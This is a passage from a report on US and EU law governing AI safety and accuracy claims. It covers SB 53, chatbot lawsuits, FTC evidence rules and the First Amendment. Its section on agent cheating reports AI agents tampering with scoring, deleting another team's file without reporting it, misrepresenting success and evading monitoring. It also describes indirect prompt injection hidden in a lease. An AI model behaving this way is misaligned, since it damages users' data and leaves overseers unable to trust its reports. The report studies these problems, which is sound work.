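| "Harmless chatbots for interactive entertainment" | Arguable; "harmless" is absolute, but a judge could find it too general | Evidence of how often chats harm users, especially young ones |
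| "Innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety | Probably puffery, since nobody can measure how decisive a step is | No obvious test |
| Users under 18 can no longer chat with or create chatbots | Factual | Attempts by testers posing as minors to open an account |

The last statement is the most useful to a parent and the easiest to prove wrong. A company that uses only the general phrases in its marketing has less legal risk but tells parents almost nothing.

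### System cards

Developers also publish system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and known risks. They are mainly for researchers, regulators and technically minded customers. A developer may advertise the same model as safe in only a few words.

A system card can support an advertisement if its tests match the claim. Suppose a card reports that a model gave harmful replies in 30 of 10,000 test conversations with simulated teenagers. The developer could advertise that result for an app that runs the same model with the same settings. The result would not support the claim "safe for teens", because simulated teenagers may behave differently from real ones and 10,000 short conversations might not reveal the effects of months of use.

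A card is much less useful for qualifying an advertisement. If a company advertises an app as safe on its download page but discloses only in the card that the filters weaken in long conversations, few parents will see the disclosure. The National Advertising Division rejected Apple's footnote and support page for a similar reason, and a technical report on another website is even further from the claim.

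If a company's model card contradicts a factual claim, the FTC could use the card to show that the claim was false and that the company knew. That doesn't work against a vague slogan. Car-service companies that sued Uber argued that its other statements contradicted its slogans, but Judge Block held that a contradiction cannot make a vague promise specific enough to rely on. A card that reports serious failures would therefore be strong evidence against the claim that a model "never gives dangerous advice", but it might not help a customer who sued over the slogan "safe AI".

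Disclosing a risk may also protect a company from the charge that it hid the risk. In the Nuna case, the buyers' claim about undisclosed dangers failed because complaints about the harness were already public on Reddit and a government website, according to Tushnet (2026), in *safety claims aren’t vague in context of child car seats*. Under New York law, the test is whether the business alone had the information or the buyer could reasonably have obtained it. An AI developer could make the same argument about a risk described deep in a long system card.

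This defence may not work elsewhere. *Judge Dismisses False Advertising Claims In Car Seat Suit, Allows Omission Claims* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California did the reverse in another car-seat case, dismissing claims about the maker's safety statements but letting claims about omissions proceed. The FTC considers what impression an advertisement gives reasonable consumers, most of whom do not look for technical reports before downloading an app.

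### State laws on false safety statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

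The law applies to few companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and that a large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. The contract assistant's maker would not be covered if it only built its product on someone else's model.

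The subject is narrow too. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
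- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes a false promise that a chatbot is safe for a lonely 14-year-old. Unless the damage is enormous, it also excludes a false claim that an AI agent will not delete a customer's files, so ordinary consumer law has to cover both.

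Within its subject, though, the ban is broader than advertising law because it covers any "statement". An executive's remark to a journalist might escape a false-advertising suit, as the Uber spokesman's did, but still violate SB 53.

SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that believed its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, but had never tested this, would have trouble showing that its public assurance was reasonable. Section 5 of the FTC Act has no such exemption, because a sincere advertiser can still deceive.

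Legislators added this exemption while amending the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales.

One contributor to the online discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban gives companies a reason to say nothing about catastrophic risk. This is a fair concern about interviews and blog posts, but it is weaker for formal reports, because SB 53 also requires some disclosures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large developers must disclose the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and whether outside evaluators took part, and that they can do so in a system card. Developers can redact what they publish, for example to protect trade secrets,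 but they must justify the redactions.

A card could meet this requirement by covering biological weapons thoroughly, without mentioning teenagers. A company that cited its SB 53 report as proof that its chatbot is "safe for families" would be using a real assessment to support a different claim, much as Workado did.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If a developer uses its framework to win customers and then ignores it, ordinary deception law could also apply. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

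### How often AI agents cheat

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from their developers. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

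*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

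| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

OpenAI could fairly advertise that GPT-6.2 Astra "cheated in 0.8% of runs in Gray Swan's 25-scenario test, the lowest rate of 20 models". It should give the date and withdraw the claim if it changes the model or a rival model records a lower rate.

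The claim "Cheats five times less often than Claude Opus 5.5" would be riskier. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 1.2% to 7.8%, so even if Astra's true rate were exactly 0.8%, Opus 5.5 could cheat anywhere from 1.5 to almost 10 times as often as Astra.

The figure could not support the claim "the safest AI model", because it measures only one kind of behaviour. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on another Gray Swan test, which measures resistance to indirect prompt injection. In these attacks, someone hides instructions for the AI in a document or web page. Resistance to them may matter more for the contract assistant than cheating does, since a landlord could hide a line in a lease telling the software to ignore the next clause.

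A customer cannot infer from the 0.8% rate how often the model will cheat at work, because the 25 scenarios used to measure it are not a random sample of anyone's tasks. The rate also does not measure how much damage each incident would do. If a company's agents ran 10,000 tasks a day and cheated at that rate, they would cheat about 80 times a day, and the claim "never cheats" would be false.

Other researchers get different figures with other tests and definitions. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs on its cybersecurity tests and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The institute counted any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action as an attempt to cheat. These figures are not comparable with Gray Swan's, so an advertiser should not put the two sets in the same chart.

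*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. In about 2% of them an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring. Such data is closer than test results to what customers experience, but it depends on which customers the researchers could observe. Test results may be unrepresentative too, because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, as Anthropic cautions.

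A seller that cites the tracker as "independent" should be ready to explain Gray Swan's business. The company pays for its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. This arrangement is very different from what the FTC alleged about Evolv's "fully independent" test, but an advertiser that was also a Gray Swan client would still do well to mention the relationship.

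A bad score can be evidence against a seller. A company whose agent cheated in 62.8% of runs might get away with calling it "safe", but would find it very hard to defend a claim that the agent "stays within the limits you set".

### Assurances to parents and teenagers

On January 8, 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies asking for stronger safeguards.

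Kentucky alleges that an AI chatbot app "deceptively markets itself as safe for minors" while its chatbots engaged children in sexual conversations and encouraged self-harm, according to Mountain Top Media's *Kentucky sues AI chatbot maker*. The state also alleges that the company misled parents and left out material facts. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports the state's claim that the app's age limits and content filters were ineffective or easy to get around.

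Kentucky's claims about age limits and filters look easier to prove than its claim that "harmless" was false. If the company told parents that the app blocked sexual content for minors, investigators could open test accounts as 13-year-olds and record what the chatbots wrote. To show that "harmless" was false, Kentucky may have to prove that the chatbots caused an injury, which is much harder when a child was already in distress.

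Character Technologies could argue that "harmless" is puffery. Block might accept that, but parents choosing an app for a child have good reason to take the word seriously and cannot easily check it because they do not see the conversations.

The company also points to what it has done since, including barring users under 18 from its chatbots. A later fix does not determine whether an earlier claim was true. The California judge in the car-seat case held that a recall and redesign did not show that the maker had misrepresented the seats' safety. Kentucky will need evidence of what the company told parents and what the chatbots were doing at the time.

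Another problem for families who sue over a free chatbot is that they cannot claim, as the Nuna car seat buyer did, that they paid too much for a product that was less safe than promised. The litterbox ruling suggests an alternative, at least in New York. The owners had received the litterbox as a gift, and the judge accepted that they could have relied on the safety claims when they decided to use it. A parent who let a child keep an app because of its safety claims could make a similar argument.

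So far the cases have produced little law. In January 2026 Character.AI settled, on secret terms, several suits by families who said it had contributed to suicides and mental health crises among young people. Kentucky's suit does not appear to have produced a ruling on the safety claims. The state has asked for an order against future deceptive promotion, according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026).

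Companies can also imply that a chatbot is safe. JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks* (2025) reports that the state's attorney general opened an inquiry in August 2025 into whether Meta and Character.AI had misled children into believing that they were receiving real mental health support. Some of the chatbots had names such as "psychologist" or "therapist". A teenager who confides in a "therapist" will probably assume that it will respond appropriately if they mention suicide, even if no advertisement has called it safe. To support that implied claim, a company would need to test how the chatbot responds to teenagers in crisis, including late in a long conversation and after they have told it not to get help.

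## Should evaluation evidence be required before release?

The campaign groups that wanted the FTC to order audits of DoNotPay's products before release, and publication of independent test results for Workado's detector, were asking for two different rules. Debates about what AI sellers should have to prove often run five together:

- Punishment afterwards: a seller faces a lawsuit or a penalty if its claim turns out to be false.
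- Evidence on file: a seller must hold evidence for each objective claim before making it.
- Evidence for implied claims: a seller must also hold evidence if its advertising only suggests that a product is reliable, expert or safe.
- Publication: a seller must show its evidence to buyers or the public.
- Approval: a seller may not release a product until an outside body has checked it.

If the contract assistant's maker keeps a sound test private, it meets a rule that requires evidence on file but not one that requires publication. If it publishes a test in which the assistant missed half the risky clauses, it meets the publication rule, but an approval body might still keep the product off the market.

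### Where each rule exists today

| Rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| Punishment afterwards | Competitors' suits under the Lanham Act; customers' suits in California |
| Evidence on file | The FTC's substantiation rule; Britain's advertising code |
| Evidence for implied claims | The FTC's rule in principle, though the agency has hardly used it this way on AI; DoNotPay's consent order, for one company |
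| Publication | California's SB 53, for large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk; the European AI Act from December 2027, though only to the organisations that use a high-risk system |
| Approval | European checks by outside assessors on some regulated products, such as certain medical devices |

The FTC's rule on implied claims is weaker in practice than its wording suggests, because the agency must first show that reasonable buyers take a factual message from the advertisement, and the seller can reply that "reliable" or "safe" is puffery. A stronger rule could settle much of that argument in advance by presuming that a seller makes a performance claim when it calls a single-purpose tool reliable or names it after a profession. The seller could rebut the presumption with a consumer survey.

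The United States also regulates software accuracy in a few areas, whatever the seller advertises. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, points to the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The FTC used it against RealPage, whose tenant-screening tool wrongly linked some applicants to criminal records, and announced a similar settlement with RentGrow in July 2026. New York City has audit and transparency rules for automated hiring tools.

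### Europe's duty to state accuracy

The European Union's AI Act contains a much broader duty to disclose accuracy, but only for high-risk systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit assessment, and AI in regulated products that need an outside assessment before sale.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The instructions for use must state that level and how it was measured. Under *Article 13*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. For example, the maker of a hiring tool might have to tell employers if the tool made more mistakes on CVs from career changers.

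The duty applies even if the company never advertised an accuracy figure. But the instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so a rejected job applicant may never see them.

No company has to comply yet. The rules for listed uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, they start on August 2, 2028. Legislators said that technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were running late, and that keeping the old date could have raised companies' costs significantly.

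The word "appropriate" is also vague. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a think-tank report, calls it "inherently difficult" to find criteria that are both general and useful for such varied systems. The Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, so legislators created the duty before anyone had agreed on how to measure compliance.

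A company's advertising can help bring its product under these rules. The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by what the provider writes in its sales materials. Suppose the contract assistant's maker advertises it in Europe for "contracts, CVs and any other document", with a picture of a manager ranking job applicants. Reviewing a supplier contract is probably not a high-risk use, but ranking applicants is.

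Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the maker could not avoid high-risk classification by excluding recruitment in its terms of service if its overall presentation promotes that use. The draft is not binding, but its approach resembles the American net impression test. It also gives companies a good reason to advertise only the uses they have tested.

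### The case for earlier evidence

Buyers of many AI products cannot check how well the products work. A bakery owner who uses an AI assistant to review a contract could pay a lawyer to check whether it missed a clause, but then the owner would no longer need the assistant.

Correction also tends to come after the harm. A student was stabbed in October 2022 with a knife that someone had carried through an Evolv scanner, and the court order about Evolv's claims came in December 2024. Even when the FTC wins, it often cannot make a company return customers' money.

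Testing usually costs least when the seller does it, because one test serves every customer. In the earlier example of an AI system that summarises patient records, a check by two doctors cost $75,000. If 100 hospitals each ran the same check, they would spend $7.5 million to learn roughly what the seller could have told them.

These arguments apply to implied claims at least as strongly as to figures. A shop owner who believes the assistant is "your own lawyer" may rely on it as much as one who read "finds 95% of risky clauses", and a sceptical buyer can at least ask about the figure. If only express claims needed evidence, a seller could avoid testing by replacing its figures with a photograph of a lawyer.

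Publishing full evaluation results would let outsiders check a seller's claims, which they cannot do when the results stay in a private file. The FTC's cases against Workado and IntelliVision relied on results that other people had already published. Evolv's customers saw only the shorter, more flattering version of its test report. Publication would also help customers who sue in states such as California, where they cannot demand the seller's evidence.

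A seller should not have to publish everything, though. Its test contracts may be confidential, and a developer could train a model on them once they were online. The seller could instead publish its method, scoring rules and all its results, including the failures, and let an outside researcher inspect the contracts in private.

### When buyers learn that an AI claim was false

Sellers might need less supervision if customers abandoned companies they caught exaggerating. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) tested how people react when they learn the truth. They asked 401 Americans to imagine shopping for health insurance and finding a fictitious company called PWXL. About half the participants read that PWXL claimed to use AI in its services, and the rest read that it claimed not to.

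On the next screen, participants read that they had fallen ill a few months later and that PWXL had covered less of the cost than they expected. They then learned whether the company had really used AI to calculate their coverage. Each participant saw one of the four combinations, then rated the company and their likelihood of renewing on seven-point scales.

| What PWXL claimed | What it did | Average attitude | Average likelihood of renewing |
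|---|---|---|---|
| It used AI | Used AI | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| It used AI | Did not use AI | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| It did not use AI | Did not use AI | 3.39 | 3.06 |
| It did not use AI | Used AI | 2.12 | 1.95 |

People who learned that PWXL had falsely claimed to use AI rated it about the same as people who learned that its claim was true. The 0.05-point difference in attitude was well within what chance could produce. However, falsely denying that it used AI lowered the company's rating by 1.27 points compared with an honest denial.

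Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla suggest that people now expect companies to exaggerate their use of AI, but may suspect something worse if a company hides it. If they are right, exposing one false boast will do little to deter others, so regulators have a reason to act earlier.

The design allows another explanation. The company that lied about using AI had also not let AI decide how much to pay a sick customer, and many participants may have felt relief at that, which could have cancelled out their annoyance at the lie. Among the companies that did not use AI, the one that falsely claimed to use it scored 0.95 points lower than the honest one. That gap is too large to be chance, but it does not isolate the effect of the lie, because participants also gave low ratings to the company that truthfully claimed to use AI.

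A sample of this size could also have missed a small penalty for boasting, of up to about 0.4 points. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla acknowledge that they used a single artificial scenario, in an industry where people may think AI is especially likely to cause harm, and that all their participants were Americans recruited through one online survey platform.

The boast was also about whether the company used AI, not how well the AI worked. A bakery owner who lost money because an AI assistant missed a clause might be much angrier than someone who learned that an insurer's software was ordinary. So the experiment is modest evidence that customers tolerate some AI washing, and very little evidence about how they react to false accuracy figures.

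### Costs, broad products and silence

Testing costs the same whether a company has many customers or few. Suppose two lawyers each spend an hour on each of 100 contracts to prepare a test for the contract assistant. At $300 an hour, this costs $60,000. For a company with 2,000 subscribers, that is $30 per subscriber, or one month's subscription, while for a company with 50 it is $1,200 per subscriber, or more than three years of income from that customer.

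The small company could test 20 contracts for $12,000 and make a weaker claim, or make no accuracy claim. But if the rule covered implied claims, the company might also have to avoid calling its product reliable, while a larger competitor could afford the testing needed to use the word. The rule could therefore protect established companies even if officials applied it fairly.

The federal government has made such costs part of its AI policy. The AI Action Plan, which the FTC followed when it set aside its order against Rytr, describes a "race for global AI dominance" and told the agency to review investigations begun under the previous administration. But according to DiResta, the agency still pursues false and unsupported claims about AI tools, though it has become more reluctant to restrict the tools themselves. The plan is therefore a serious obstacle to an approval rule, but a much smaller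 one to requiring evidence for advertising.

Purnell and Thierer (2026) make a related argument in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, written for the free-market think tank. They warn that differing state laws raise compliance costs and discourage smaller firms and startups, because a company generally cannot build a separate version of its chatbot for each state. This is a good argument against fifty different evidence rules, but it is less persuasive against a single national standard, which could replace some of those differing laws.

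People use the same general-purpose chatbot to plan a holiday, write a eulogy and interpret a blood test, and no developer can test every use. A law requiring evidence for everything a product might do would therefore be impossible to obey. A rule tied to advertising would require developers to test only what they advertise. A company that sells "an expert on any topic" cannot test that promise in full, but it can choose to promise less.

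Even a developer willing to provide evidence may not have a good test. There is often little evidence that the benchmarks developers cite measure what their names suggest. If the government required every developer to publish the same scores, companies would have a strong reason to train for those tests, and buyers might trust the scores more because the government had chosen the tests.

An evidence rule could also leave buyers with less information. The contract assistant's maker might replace "finds 95% of risky clauses" with "the smarter way to sign". In theory, competitors with good results would keep advertising them and buyers would become suspicious of any company that didn't, but this requires buyers to notice that the results are missing. In the Airbnb study, vague praise raised bookings about as much as an objective detail did, so a seller might lose few sales by dropping the number.

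If an evidence requirement also covered implied claims, a seller could not avoid it by suggesting what it had stopped saying outright. It could still avoid the requirement by relying on pure puffery. Only a duty to publish evaluation results, whether or not the company advertises them, would prevent that, and such a duty is harder to defend under the US Constitution.

Another danger is that regulators will choose which truths matter. Purnell and Thierer argue that enforcing the FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy would require the agency to compare developers' stated ideologies and source code with their systems' output. They expect future administrations to use that power for their own political ends. They also argue that buyers can already learn about a model's leanings from published research and independent reviews, as they can with video games.

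Reviews are a reasonable way to check chatbots for political bias, since a newspaper can put the same questions to several of them and print the replies. They are less useful for a contract assistant, because a reviewer would first need contracts marked by lawyers. Having officials check claims is also less politically risky when the seller sets the standard. An official can check "dinners you can cook in 30 minutes" with a clock, but would have to take a position on history to check "unbiased history".

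Other critics of the proposal accept this distinction. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal and objects to officials "subjectively policing AI outputs", but it strongly supports action against companies that deceive consumers about their AI products.

### What the First Amendment allows

American law treats claims a company chooses to make differently from statements the government forces it to make. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state could require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, as long as the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

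The Court applied those limits strictly in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics to post a notice about free or low-cost services from the state, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not cover the notice because it described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic.

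California had also required unlicensed clinics to disclose in their advertisements that they had no licence, in some places in as many as 13 languages. The Court found this requirement too burdensome, even though the disclosure was a plain fact about the clinics themselves. A requirement to disclose facts about an AI product could be struck down for the same reason.

Checking a voluntary claim raises fewer difficulties. If the contract assistant's maker advertises "finds 95% of risky clauses", the company chose the subject and the number, and the FTC asks only whether it has support for them. The company can end its obligation by withdrawing the claim. In the pomegranate juice case, the court limited the FTC's order but still let the agency demand a clinical trial for a disease claim.

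If the law instead required every maker of a contract assistant to publish an error rate, the government would choose what companies had to discuss, and even a company that had advertised nothing would have to speak. The error rate depends on who decides that a clause is risky, even if it looks purely factual. A company that disagreed with the official definition could argue that the law made it endorse someone else's judgement.

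A narrower publication rule could require a company that advertises a test result to publish the method and the full results. The company would be disclosing facts about its own product and could avoid the duty by not advertising the result. A court would probably uphold this rule more readily than a general duty to publish, unless it demanded something unreasonable, such as the full report inside every advertisement.

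In their joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation similarly say that Section 5 covers companies' claims about their products, not the output of an expressive product. They compare the FTC's accuracy proposal to an agency ordering newspapers to change their editing or print a warning if it considers them insufficiently accurate.

The groups still want more transparency and think some disclosure laws could survive a challenge. They suggest model cards, which describe a model's technical features in a standard format. They also suggest making companies publish their system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before a user types anything. These prompts already exist, so a company would not have to write a new statement or take a side in a political dispute. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported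 some disclosure of system prompts.

A buyer could discover secret steering by reading a system prompt, but would learn little about performance. If the contract assistant's prompt reads "flag every risky clause", the buyer still does not know how many the assistant misses.

Buyers need test results, but the groups are more cautious about requiring them. They think benchmarks are too flawed for the government to mandate now, and that a mandate would probably raise First Amendment concerns. They would reconsider if researchers agreed on better benchmarks. For now, they accept benchmarks as support for claims that developers already choose to make. This is consistent because a benchmark can be a poor measure of AI models in general and still be good evidence for one carefully worded claim.

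The ACLU separates speech from conduct. It considers a developer's choices about what a chatbot should say to be protected expression, much like a newspaper's editorial decisions. But it accepts regulation of AI that helps decide who gets a job, a home, credit or health care. It notes that courts have repeatedly upheld the Fair Credit Reporting Act as a regulation of commercial speech. By contrast, it cites *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that would have made social media companies report their policies on politically charged topics.

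By this reasoning, a legislature would have more freedom to require accuracy figures for a tenant-screening tool than for a general chatbot. An approval rule for chatbots would be the hardest to defend, because courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone has heard it. The digital-rights groups already consider the FTC's non-binding proposal a prior restraint.

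### The rules applied to three products

The effect of each rule depends heavily on the product. The three products discussed below are the app that suggests "dinners you can cook in 30 minutes", the contract assistant, and the system marketed to hospitals as producing a summary with "every allergy and current medicine".

| Rule | Recipe app | Contract assistant | Clinical summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
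| Punishment afterwards | Usually enough for cooking times | Weak, because owners rarely discover a missed clause | Too late for an injured patient |
| Evidence on file | A cheap test with a clock | Contracts marked by lawyers, before the maker advertises "95%" | Records checked by doctors, before the maker advertises "every" |
| Evidence for implied claims | Matters if the app seems safe for people with allergies | Covers "your own lawyer" as well as the figure | Covers "trusted by doctors" if hospitals take it to mean that omissions are rare |
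| Publication | Little benefit | Lets buyers compare products | Lets a hospital see whether the tested records resemble its own |
| Approval | Out of proportion | Would probably cost more than it saves | The strongest case of the three |

The existing rules on express claims are nearly sufficient for the recipe app, because a cook will notice if dinner takes longer than advertised and can delete the app. Allergies are the exception. If the app lets users tick "nut allergy" and then shows a green badge beside some recipes, many will assume those recipes are safe for them, even if the company never calls them safe. The company should have tested those recipes before launch, and an evidence rule for implied claims would make that duty clear.

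For the contract assistant, requiring evidence for implied claims would help most, because its maker can easily suggest a lawyer's skill without stating a number. Conditional publication would also help, because a buyer could see that one product was tested on leases and another on software licences, and choose the one that fits their business. The cost to a maker with 50 customers is a real objection, but that maker could still sell the assistant as "a second pair of eyes, not yet tested against lawyers", which an approval rule would not allow.

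A clinical summariser can injure a patient who never saw an advertisement for it and did not choose it. A rule that applies only to marketing claims would not protect that patient if the maker advertised modestly and the hospital bought the system anyway. This is the best argument for going beyond advertising law and requiring a minimum performance, or at least an accuracy figure that the hospital receives automatically.

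Europe's rules would require some of this if the summariser counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products whose deadline moved further back, so from August 2028 the maker would have to tell hospitals how accurate the summariser was in testing.

Waiting for approval can also harm patients. If the summariser is good, each month of delay leaves doctors reading records by hand, and tired doctors miss allergies too. The assessor also checks a particular version, and the underlying model's supplier may release a better model before the assessment is finished.

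The European timetable makes this worse. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect can generally stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore keep selling an old summariser to private hospitals without stating its accuracy, but would have to meet the requirements before selling a significantly redesigned version that missed fewer allergies.
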